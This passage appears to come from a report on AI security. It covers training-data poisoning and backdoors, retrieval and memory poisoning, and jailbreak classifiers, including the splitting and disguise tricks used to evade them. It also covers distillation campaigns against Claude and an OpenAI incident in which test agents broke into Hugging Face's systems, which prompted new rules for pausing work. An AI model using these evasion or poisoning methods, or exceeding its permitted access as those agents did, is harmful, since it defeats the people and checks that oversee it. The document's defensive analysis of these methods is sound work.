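For the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and found comments on 3.4 per cent of them. In their copies of these pages, they then replaced real comments with their own. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9 per cent of the replacements.

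The last probability combines three filters from an open training pipeline, Dolma 3. Rules about matters such as length and repetition passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what remained. Together they let through about 5.5 per cent. The full estimate is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

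An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would then need about

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 attempts

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker tried only pages that have one, the number would drop to 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300. Automated posting could make either number of attempts.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. Many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal, and in a related count fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Other developers use different filters. Above all, the figure of 250 comes from long documents that are largely gibberish, while the comments in this test were fluent questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 such comments would create a backdoor. The calculation only estimates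 how much posting it would take to get that many into the data.

Some developers now have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training, and attacks written in natural-sounding text are much more likely to survive this step. In Graf and colleagues' test, the gibberish attack survived rewriting in 1.2 per cent of documents, while a fluent claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

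The team then trained models on such brand claims and measured how often each model favoured the attacker's brand, compared with a clean model of the same size. The table gives the difference in percentage points when the claims made up 0.1 per cent of training tokens.

| Parameters | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
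| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to answer requests, removed more of the shift in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their agent backdoor survived clean training and was stronger in larger models. One plausible reason is that instruction tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can overwrite a brand preference, but almost never includes the trigger needed to correct a backdoor. The two experiments also used different model sizes and measures. A developer would be unwise to rely on later training to remove the effects of poisoned data.

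Some opponents of AI run services that feed deliberately faulty text to web crawlers, and some of that text has already reached public archives. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found 564 documents from three such sites in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb, a released training set. They also checked one service's output by hand and found errors such as broken logic in 66.5 per cent of its code samples. Yet 93.6 per cent of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 per cent of real code. The filters check the format of a file but not whether the code works.

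Most of this text aims to lower the general quality of a model, and here the share of bad data probably does decide the outcome. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured the relative increase Δ in a model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on clean data. The increase roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. A few hundred faulty files among billions should therefore do little general damage. The same number would be a much bigger worry if they all taught one hidden behaviour.

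### Who may change stored data

A company can control changes to the data it has collected much more tightly than it can control the web. Suppose the company with the mail assistant also trains a small model to sort incoming mail, using 20,000 emails that staff have labelled as invoices, credit notes, orders and so on. Anyone who can edit the labels without being noticed can change how the model sorts mail.

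The company therefore separates the right to read the data from the rights to propose and approve changes. Data scientists may read it. Labellers may propose a new version but can't overwrite the old one. A few reviewers may approve changes, but not their own. The training job can read approved versions but can't write anything. Storage administrators can move files and restore backups but can't approve their contents. The same rules should cover the programs that clean and filter the data, since one altered line in a filter can change thousands of records.

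Approval by a second person comes from software development, where a colleague reviews each change before it takes effect. It protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen password. Approval fatigue is a risk here too. A reviewer is more likely to notice a problem if the software shows exactly which records differ and how many.

These permissions don't help if an intruder gets around them and edits the files directly. To detect such edits, the company stores a hash of each file, a short string that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if even one label changes. An intruder who can replace the data may be able to replace the stored hash too, so the company adds a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to forge a new one.

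In its guidance, the NSA asks organisations to sign the original data and to have each later revision signed by the person who made it. A lasting change to a record is added as a new entry and doesn't overwrite the old one. The history is kept in a signed, append-only log, from which nobody can remove entries. The purpose is to ensure that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

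With one hash for the whole set, the company would learn that something had changed but not what. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with sound recordings, uses a Merkle tree instead. The software first computes a hash for each record:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the raw file ‖ hash of the processed file)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. The software then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. Changing any label changes the root. To prove that one record belongs to a set of N, the company needs about log₂ N hashes, or 15 for its 20,000 emails. It can also publish the root somewhere it doesn't control, so that nobody can rewrite the history later without being caught.

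The training job has to enforce these controls. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training job checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. The NSA tells organisations to abort training if the database fails its certificate check, and then to audit the whole database.

### One legitimate change and one unauthorised change

A routine correction goes through the company's pipeline like this:

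1. Maya, a labeller, notices that 40 credit notes carry the label "invoice". She proposes version 8, which corrects them, and signs her change. Version 7 stays as it was.
2. The software compares the two versions. It shows Tom, a reviewer, the 40 changed labels and confirms that nothing else differs.
3. Tom reads the emails, agrees with Maya and approves the change.
4. A signing service checks that two different people with the right permissions have signed. It computes the root of version 8, signs it, and adds an entry to the record with both names, the time, the reason and the roots of both versions.
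5. The training job reads the latest entry, recomputes the root from the files and checks the signature. Both match, so it trains the model and stores the version number with it.

Suppose an intruder steals a storage administrator's password and edits 300 records in version 8 so that the model will learn to treat any email containing a certain phrase as an approved invoice. Maya and Tom don't know about the edits because the intruder never proposes a change. When the training job next runs, it computes a different root, the signature doesn't match, and the job stops with an alert. Staff compare the leaves with those of a backup, find the 300 altered records, restore the data and cancel the password.

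An intruder who understands the pipeline will try something else.

| Next attempt | What has to stop it |
|---|---|
| Compute a new root for the altered data | Without the private key, the intruder can't sign it |
| Sign the new root with another key | The training job accepts only keys on a fixed list |
| Put back an old version with a known fault, whose signature is still valid | The job accepts only the latest version in the record |
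| Alter the data after the check but before the model reads it | The job checks the data again as it loads |
| Remove the check from the training job | The job's own code needs approval and a signature |
| Propose the change through Maya's stolen account | Tom has to notice it |

Checking data as it loads is hard because training jobs shuffle their data and may mix sets from several suppliers. *Sentry* (2025) describes a way round this. Each supplier signs a digest of its data set, computed with a type of hash that can be added together. As each batch goes to the graphics processor, the software adds the batch's hashes to a running total for each supplier. The order of the additions doesn't affect the total, so unaltered data still matches the signed digest after shuffling.

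The private key then becomes the most valuable thing in the pipeline. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that produces a signed list of the data set, model and settings behind each training job. Its prototype signs everything with one key held by the platform, so anyone who stole that key could forge records for every job. Separate keys for labellers, reviewers and the training platform would limit the damage. A company can also keep each key in hardware that signs on request but never reveals it.

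### What a signature can't show

A valid signature proves that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was harmless at that point. If a reviewer approves a poisoned batch, the pipeline will protect it from changes just as it protects clean data.

Phantom Transfer shows how hard it can be to screen training data. Draganov and colleagues told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining short answers looked harmless, for example that 15 degrees Celsius is 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still named the target as their favourite much more often than models trained on a clean set.

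The team tried eleven ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. In one, a model received a full description of the attack and removed any suspicious examples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. The team also trained a classifier on samples of the poisoned data, but it picked the right one of five data sets only about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

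In the main tests, the attacker had written every answer in the training set. This assumption favours the attacker and fits a dishonest supplier better than an outsider who adds a few records. Against such a supplier, knowing where the data came from is more useful than reading it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on the finished model. These checks sometimes revealed their attack, but less often when the behaviour depended on a password.

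Ordinary performance tests cannot replace those checks, because a good backdoor does not noticeably change a model's ordinary performance. NSA suggests that an abrupt change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to outdated data, so a model with such a backdoor would not show either sign. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model, and never produced the malicious command when given a standard set of requests without the trigger.

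### Rollback and retraining

A company may therefore learn about poisoned data only long after training. Suppose Tom hears in June that a batch of 500 emails, which the company bought in March, contained planted examples. He checks the record and finds that the batch entered the dataset in version 5. Every model trained on versions 5 to 8 is now suspect, as are any models built from those models and any training data they generated.

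The company puts the model trained on version 4 back into service while it repairs the data. Going back to version 4 permanently would discard Maya's corrections, so the staff create version 9, which is version 8 without the bad batch. They then retrain from weights that were never trained on the batch. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data would take less compute, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived three stages of clean training. If the staff know the trigger, they can test whether the new model still responds to it.

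The staff also have to look for copies of the bad emails elsewhere in the data. Hashes find only exact copies because, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains, a tiny change of wording gives a completely different hash even though the meaning is the same. Software that searches for similar text can find more copies, but it also produces some false matches.

NSA accepts that organisations sometimes need to delete old data, which can conflict with keeping a record that nobody can erase. One solution is to delete the email but keep its hash and its entry in the record, so the company can still show which versions included it.

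If another firm does the retraining, the company may want proof that the firm left out the bad batch. AIBoMGen's signed list lets a customer compare a data set's hash with the hash recorded during training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) goes further with a method that replays randomly chosen steps of the training run. This can provide evidence that a run did not use certain data, whereas most earlier statistical methods could only show that it did.

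A small mail sorter is cheap to retrain, but retraining a very large model may cost so much that the developer keeps the suspect model and restricts what it can do. Hu and colleagues consider monitoring an agent's actions the more practical defence in any case, because nobody can guarantee that training data on that scale is clean.

### Checking data on arrival

Bad data is easiest to reject before it is stored. NSA advises organisations to check a data set before accepting it, keep suspicious data out of storage, and digitally sign the set on arrival. The checks they can make depend on where the data came from.

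Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses. When the owner of an address lets it expire, anyone can buy it and change the images at that address. The NSA estimates that an attacker can often gain enough control of such a collection for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. Hashes work well against this attack. The people who compile the list publish a hash of each image, and developers discard any download that doesn't match.

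Wikipedia poses a different problem because it publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule. An attacker can edit a page just before Wikipedia copies it, and the edit will stay in the copy even if an editor removes it from the page minutes later. NSA cites an estimate that attackers could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. The agency recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them.

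A general web crawl has no trusted original to hash and no editors to review it. NSA proposes trusting a piece of information only if it appears on many different sites. This hinders an attacker who has to buy or break into each site much more than one who can post the same claim in thousands of comment sections. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that outsiders have added. Removing comments would also remove a lot of useful discussion, so it suits some developers better than others. NSA advises organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it.

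Users' ratings and corrections can shape a model directly. NSA asks organisations to hold user feedback to the same security standards as training data. A company can keep feedback in a separate area until somebody has reviewed it, and limit how many examples it accepts from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 250 examples has to run at least 50 accounts. The limit won't stop an attacker who has thousands of accounts, but it makes that attacker easier to spot.

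Reviewing each data source separately can miss attacks spread across several sources. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied separate attackers who poison different training stages, one through example answers and the other through preferences between answers. With one common training method, the attacks worked only in combination. With another, splitting the same amount of poison across both stages worked better than putting it all in one. The company should therefore test the model after the last stage as well as check the data for each stage.

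Purchased data is the easiest to trace, since there is a contract and a supplier to ask, but it is still hard to inspect. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless maths problems. Three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality all did poorly, and most versions found none of the poisoned examples. Language models were also unreliable judges in Zhang and colleagues' study, where six models agreed only weakly to moderately with people about which documents contained errors, while the human reviewers agreed almost perfectly with one another.

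A company can get better evidence from its data supplier. The NSA recommends asking for a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised, and the supplier's signature lets the company check that it received what the supplier sent. The company can also limit how much of its data comes from any one supplier, and fine-tune a small test model on each new batch before adding the batch to the main set.

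The same caution applies to finished models. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned data sets and poisoned model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The NSA advises asking a developer for assurances about the model's training data, and being wary of a model that comes without them.

### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Anyone who can add a document to a store that an assistant searches can influence the assistant's answers immediately, without retraining the model. The document can contain planted instructions or just a false statement.

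An attacker can steer a model's answers with very little planted text. In *Confundo* (2026), a single planted passage was enough to steer the answer to a chosen question, and making it longer than about 32 words didn't help further. The complete attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time with each of two models. In *CamoDocs* (2026), the attack used ten planted documents for each of 100 questions. These 1,000 documents made up about 0.019 per cent of a store of more than 5.2 million, but the search software retrieved more than 92 per cent of them.

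Filters help to some extent. One defence in the *CamoDocs* tests groups similar documents and removes suspicious clusters. When the attacker planted 25 documents per question, they formed a more obvious cluster and the defence removed about half of them. The attack then succeeded 19 per cent of the time. An attacker can avoid this by planting fewer documents. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that simple filters, such as removing unnatural-sounding text, were not enough. The best results came from combining checks on the retrieved documents with a limit on how much any one document can influence the answer.

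Since one short passage can be enough, it makes sense to control who can write to the store. The company can let all staff propose documents but put only approved ones in the collection the assistant searches for questions about payments. For less sensitive questions, the assistant can search a wider collection. The record of changes works as it does for training data, but recovery is easier because deleting a bad document from the store ends its direct effect without retraining. The company still has to correct any answers people have relied on and check whether the assistant saved the false information elsewhere.

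An assistant that writes notes to its own memory can turn a stranger's text into something it later treats as established fact. Suppose a supplier's email claims that the supplier has a new bank account, and the assistant saves the number. A month later, an employee asks the assistant to pay that supplier. By then the email is no longer in the context, and the note looks like the company's own information.

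The company can prevent this by storing each note with its source and date, and by keeping the label "outside email" on the note whenever the assistant uses it. A payment rule that refuses account numbers from outside email will then still work a month later. The assistant can save a user's own preferences freely, but a note based on outside text should need the user's approval or expire after a short time. Notes from one user's sessions should also stay out of everyone else's, so that one planted email can't affect the whole company. The three retrieval studies tested document stores, not memory, so it is less certain how well these measures would hold up against a determined attacker. The dates would still let the company remove everything the assistant saved after it read a malicious email.

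## Monitoring queries, outputs and access patterns

People can misuse a model even if its training data is clean. A user may ask for instructions that the provider prohibits, or collect the model's answers to train a rival. The provider can monitor its traffic for both kinds of misuse at three levels.

| Level | What the provider logs | What it computes | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query and its answer | The text of both | A score for prohibited content | Jailbreaks and requests for dangerous instructions |
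| One account over time | Times, volumes, refusals and payment plan | Request rates and unusual sequences of queries | Repeated probing; heavy collection through one account |
| Many accounts together | Network addresses, payment details, timing and prompt patterns | Links between accounts, and each linked group's total activity | Distillation attacks spread over many accounts |

### Screening a request and its answer

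A content classifier, unlike an injection classifier, checks what a user asks for and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. Its developers wrote a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. For example, Claude may help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. They generated artificial training examples from these rules and added a large pool of harmless text to keep false positives down. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the model writes them. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

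According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It also added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around this defence. Some attackers split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", which the answer classifier couldn't decode without seeing the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

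The successor checks each answer together with its request, in three steps:

1. A linear probe screens everything. As Claude writes, it computes internal values called activations, and the probe adds these up with learned weights to get a score. It averages the score over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't raise an alarm. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing.
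2. If the score is above a threshold, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer. This happens for about 5.5 per cent of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three others. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

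| System | Added computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

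The final system clearly saves a lot of compute, adding only about 1 per cent to what the model needs to run. Its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent comes from a month of real traffic and includes any genuine attacks, so the false positive rate can't be higher than that. At a million requests a day, it would refuse about 500. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop in the refusal rate, but this is relative to the first published system's 0.38 per cent. The drop from the older design in the table is about a third.

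The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker, because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks in any system. If the first and last designs were equally robust and all attempts were independent, the last would still do at least this well about 15 per cent of the time. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody in the test found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all the target questions. But nobody had found one in the third design either, until experts outside the test programme found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

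Some misuse doesn't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that told their customers everyone on them was human. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary roleplay product, and nothing in an individual conversation revealed the fraud.

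### Limits and sequence tests for one account

A rate limit restricts how fast an account can send requests. In a common design, each account has an allowance of up to B requests, which refills at r requests per minute. In t minutes the account can send at most

N = B + rt

An account with an allowance of 100 requests and a refill of one per minute can make at most 1,540 requests in the first day. A limit like this slows an attacker who is testing variations of a jailbreak and makes copying a model through one account very slow.

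Heavy use can also be suspicious when it stays within the limit. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum, heavy use relative to the subscription price, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs fit a subscription shared by a whole team, and the agencies say the accused companies bought such subscriptions in bulk. An honest customer who has just moved a busy product to the service can show the same signs.

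Early detectors of model extraction analyzed the sequence of queries. PRADA, a 2019 detector designed for image classifiers, measured the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the model had put in the same class. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The extraction attacks of the time used artificial images spaced at regular distances, which distorted the curve, so PRADA used a standard statistical test to check whether the distances fit a bell curve.

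An attacker could avoid the test by sending natural images or by dividing the queries among several accounts. The approach is even harder to apply to language models, because distillation works well with questions that a real customer might ask. Anthropic now uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts, including prompts that try to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step. This reasoning is valuable because another model can be trained on it to reach answers the same way.

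Sequences of requests can still help reveal preparation for an attack. In one case, an AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected most of them, and the lab then ran a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. A long run of varied, rejected requests on one theme is easy to recognise if it comes from one account, but an attacker can spread the requests across several accounts.

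### 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What the queries aimed at | What linked the accounts to the company |
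|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

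Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Under the rate limit in the example above, one account would need about 30 years to collect that many answers, but 24,000 accounts could do it in less than ten hours. A limit strict enough to prevent this would make the service useless to many paying customers.

The averages in some later cases were lower still. The figures in the last column are simple divisions of Anthropic's totals.

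| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in spring 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |

The first row comes from a letter to US senators described in The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Six or 26 requests a day is ordinary use. About 850 is a lot for one person, but a coding agent working all day might send that many. Averages can also hide some very busy accounts. Moonshot's first campaign used only "hundreds" of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 per account, so per-account limits do have some use.

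By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. The largest was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.

### How a provider links accounts

Most of the accounts came from proxy services, which resell access to Claude in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

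To find such a network, a provider can treat the accounts as points in a graph:

1. It draws a line between two accounts that have something unusual in common, such as a payment card, a network address or a long, nearly identical prompt.
2. It gives each line a weight according to how rare the shared feature is. A university's network address connects thousands of unrelated students, so it counts for little. A stolen card that paid for 40 accounts counts for a lot.
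3. It treats strongly connected accounts as one group and adds up their activity.

If 300 accounts each send 40 requests a day, no single account stands out. Together they send 12,000, and the provider can check whether those requests concentrate on one ability or repeat one template. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

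Synchronised traffic helped to expose DeepSeek's accounts, which also shared payment methods. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and timing provided evidence there too. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Some newer methods leave fewer traces of this kind. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Those requests came from real users with their own tasks, so they had no common template. SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that had logged other people's conversations with Claude. Monitoring SenseTime's own accounts could not have revealed those purchases. Proxy services also use API keys (passwords that let software use a model) stolen from legitimate customers, so the traffic appears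 to come from those customers.

### What the accused companies and their critics say

The day after the February disclosure, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported that none of the three companies had made a statement. Alibaba hadn't answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) reported on the June accusation. The article quoted Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and said the whole industry uses distillation.

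In July, outsiders speculated that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied this and attributed K3's performance to original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation couldn't explain its performance. After a White House official accused Moonshot of drawing on Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, another Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since the two models were released only 15 days apart (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless and added that many US companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence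 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Fifteen days is much too short to train a model like K3 from scratch, so Fable can't be the source of most of its abilities. But a developer can add distilled examples in a final round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time. The NSA, CISA and FBI said in September that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3, and that it had been distilling older American models since at least mid-2025.

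Moonshot's replies cover how K3 got its abilities but not who sent the queries in Anthropic's logs. The evidence about who sent them is detailed, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Anthropic has published totals and descriptions of the signals without releasing the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. OpenAI and Google have reported similar attacks on their own models, which makes the general pattern more credible but doesn't confirm any particular total.

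### Where legitimate use ends

Anthropic defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to copy a model's abilities without permission. Logs can show the scale and sometimes the concealment, but not what a customer did with the answers. A company comparing models before buying one might send thousands of similar questions, just as a company training a model does.

Providers also have different rules about who may be a customer. Anthropic doesn't sell to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI and Google lawfully serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). An account belonging to one of these subsidiaries is therefore evidence of a violation at Anthropic but an ordinary business account at OpenAI or Google.

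Many people also found the complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that the cases differ because authors can sue an American company in American courts, while the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access restrictions. The legal remedies do differ, but that doesn't settle whether a model's answers deserve more protection than the books used to train it.

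A provider can monitor its service without settling that question. False identities, stolen cards, resale and access from excluded countries all break its terms, and it can find evidence of them in its own records. Rules against these are easier to enforce fairly than a rule about what a customer intends to do with the answers.

### Countermeasures

Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes attackers had used most to set up fraudulent accounts. It can also require users to prove their identity if it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country. It tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together, rather than banning them one at a time. Even this may not end a campaign, since the traffic quickly moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed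 to Alibaba.

Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude shows a summary of its reasoning and gives the customer's software only a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn these references back into the full reasoning in a new session. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before the reasoning, because attackers often used such changes to reveal it.

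Content classifiers can protect particular abilities of a model, but attackers may then turn to other models. Zhipu, another Chinese lab, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker.

The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. The agencies also report that distillers test answers for signs of such defences. A company needs to be very sure about an account before altering its answers, and in doubtful cases an open refusal or an identity check is fairer.

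Sharing information helps providers because a proxy network can split its traffic among them, so that each sees only part of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about these attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. Just Security argues that private defences can't change the attackers' incentives, and calls for sanctions. The growth from 16 million exchanges by three labs to 151 million by Alibaba alone fits that view, although some of the increase may come from better detection.

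### Two hundred bad accounts in a million

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 200 belong to distillers. A detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others:

0.95 × 200 = 190 true alarms

0.005 × 999,800 ≈ 5,000 false alarms

Only 190 of about 5,190 alarms, or 3.7 per cent, are real. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 1,300 hours. Banning every flagged account without review would punish 26 honest customers for each distiller.

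Now suppose the provider adds a second signal. The first detector looks for repetitive prompts, and the second checks for payment details that also appear on other suspicious accounts. The second signal catches 90 per cent of bad accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If the two signals make their errors independently, requiring both gives

0.90 × 190 = 171 true alarms

0.01 × 5,000 = 50 false alarms

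About 77 per cent of the alarms are now real. The price is 19 more missed accounts.

The benefit of combining the two signals depends on how independent their false alarms are. A university course might have 60 students who use the same prompt template and accounts that the university pays for with one card, so both signals would flag all of them for the same innocent reason. The third row of the table assumes that, because of cases like this, the second signal also flags 20 per cent of the first signal's false alarms.

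| Rule | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal only | 190 | 5,000 | 3.7% |
| Both signals, independent errors | 171 | 50 | 77% |
| Both signals, related errors | 171 | 1,000 | 15% |
| Either signal, independent errors | 199 | 14,950 | 1.3% |

A provider should therefore choose signals that use different kinds of evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe that reads the model's activations and classifiers that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. That test measured missed attacks, so it doesn't show that the false alarms were equally independent.

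Reviewing groups instead of accounts also saves work. If the 171 distillers' accounts belong to three proxy networks, a reviewer decides three cases, each with far more evidence than a single account provides. But a mistake affects a whole group, so the reviewer has to check that the links between accounts are sound before banning them all.

### From an alert to a pause

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI set out rules for responding to alerts. They apply to models in internal training, testing and coding work, not to customers' queries. A monitoring model reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and the rules then work like this:

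1. The system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes up.
2. The most severe alerts, such as one about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
3. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and on tools to find and halt every run of a given type.

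On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its internal network. Staff traced the scan to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. Under the new pause rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it made that judgement knowing what to look for, and staff can still misjudge a timely alert, as they did in June.

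Responding quickly matters for distillation too. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each hour of delay would have let through about 125,000 more exchanges. But a provider can't simply apply OpenAI's pause rule to its customers, because suspending one by mistake might shut down a hospital's booking system, whereas pausing an experiment delays some research. If the provider relied on the first signal alone, a 30-minute pause rule would also require staff to investigate 5,000 honest customers under time pressure.

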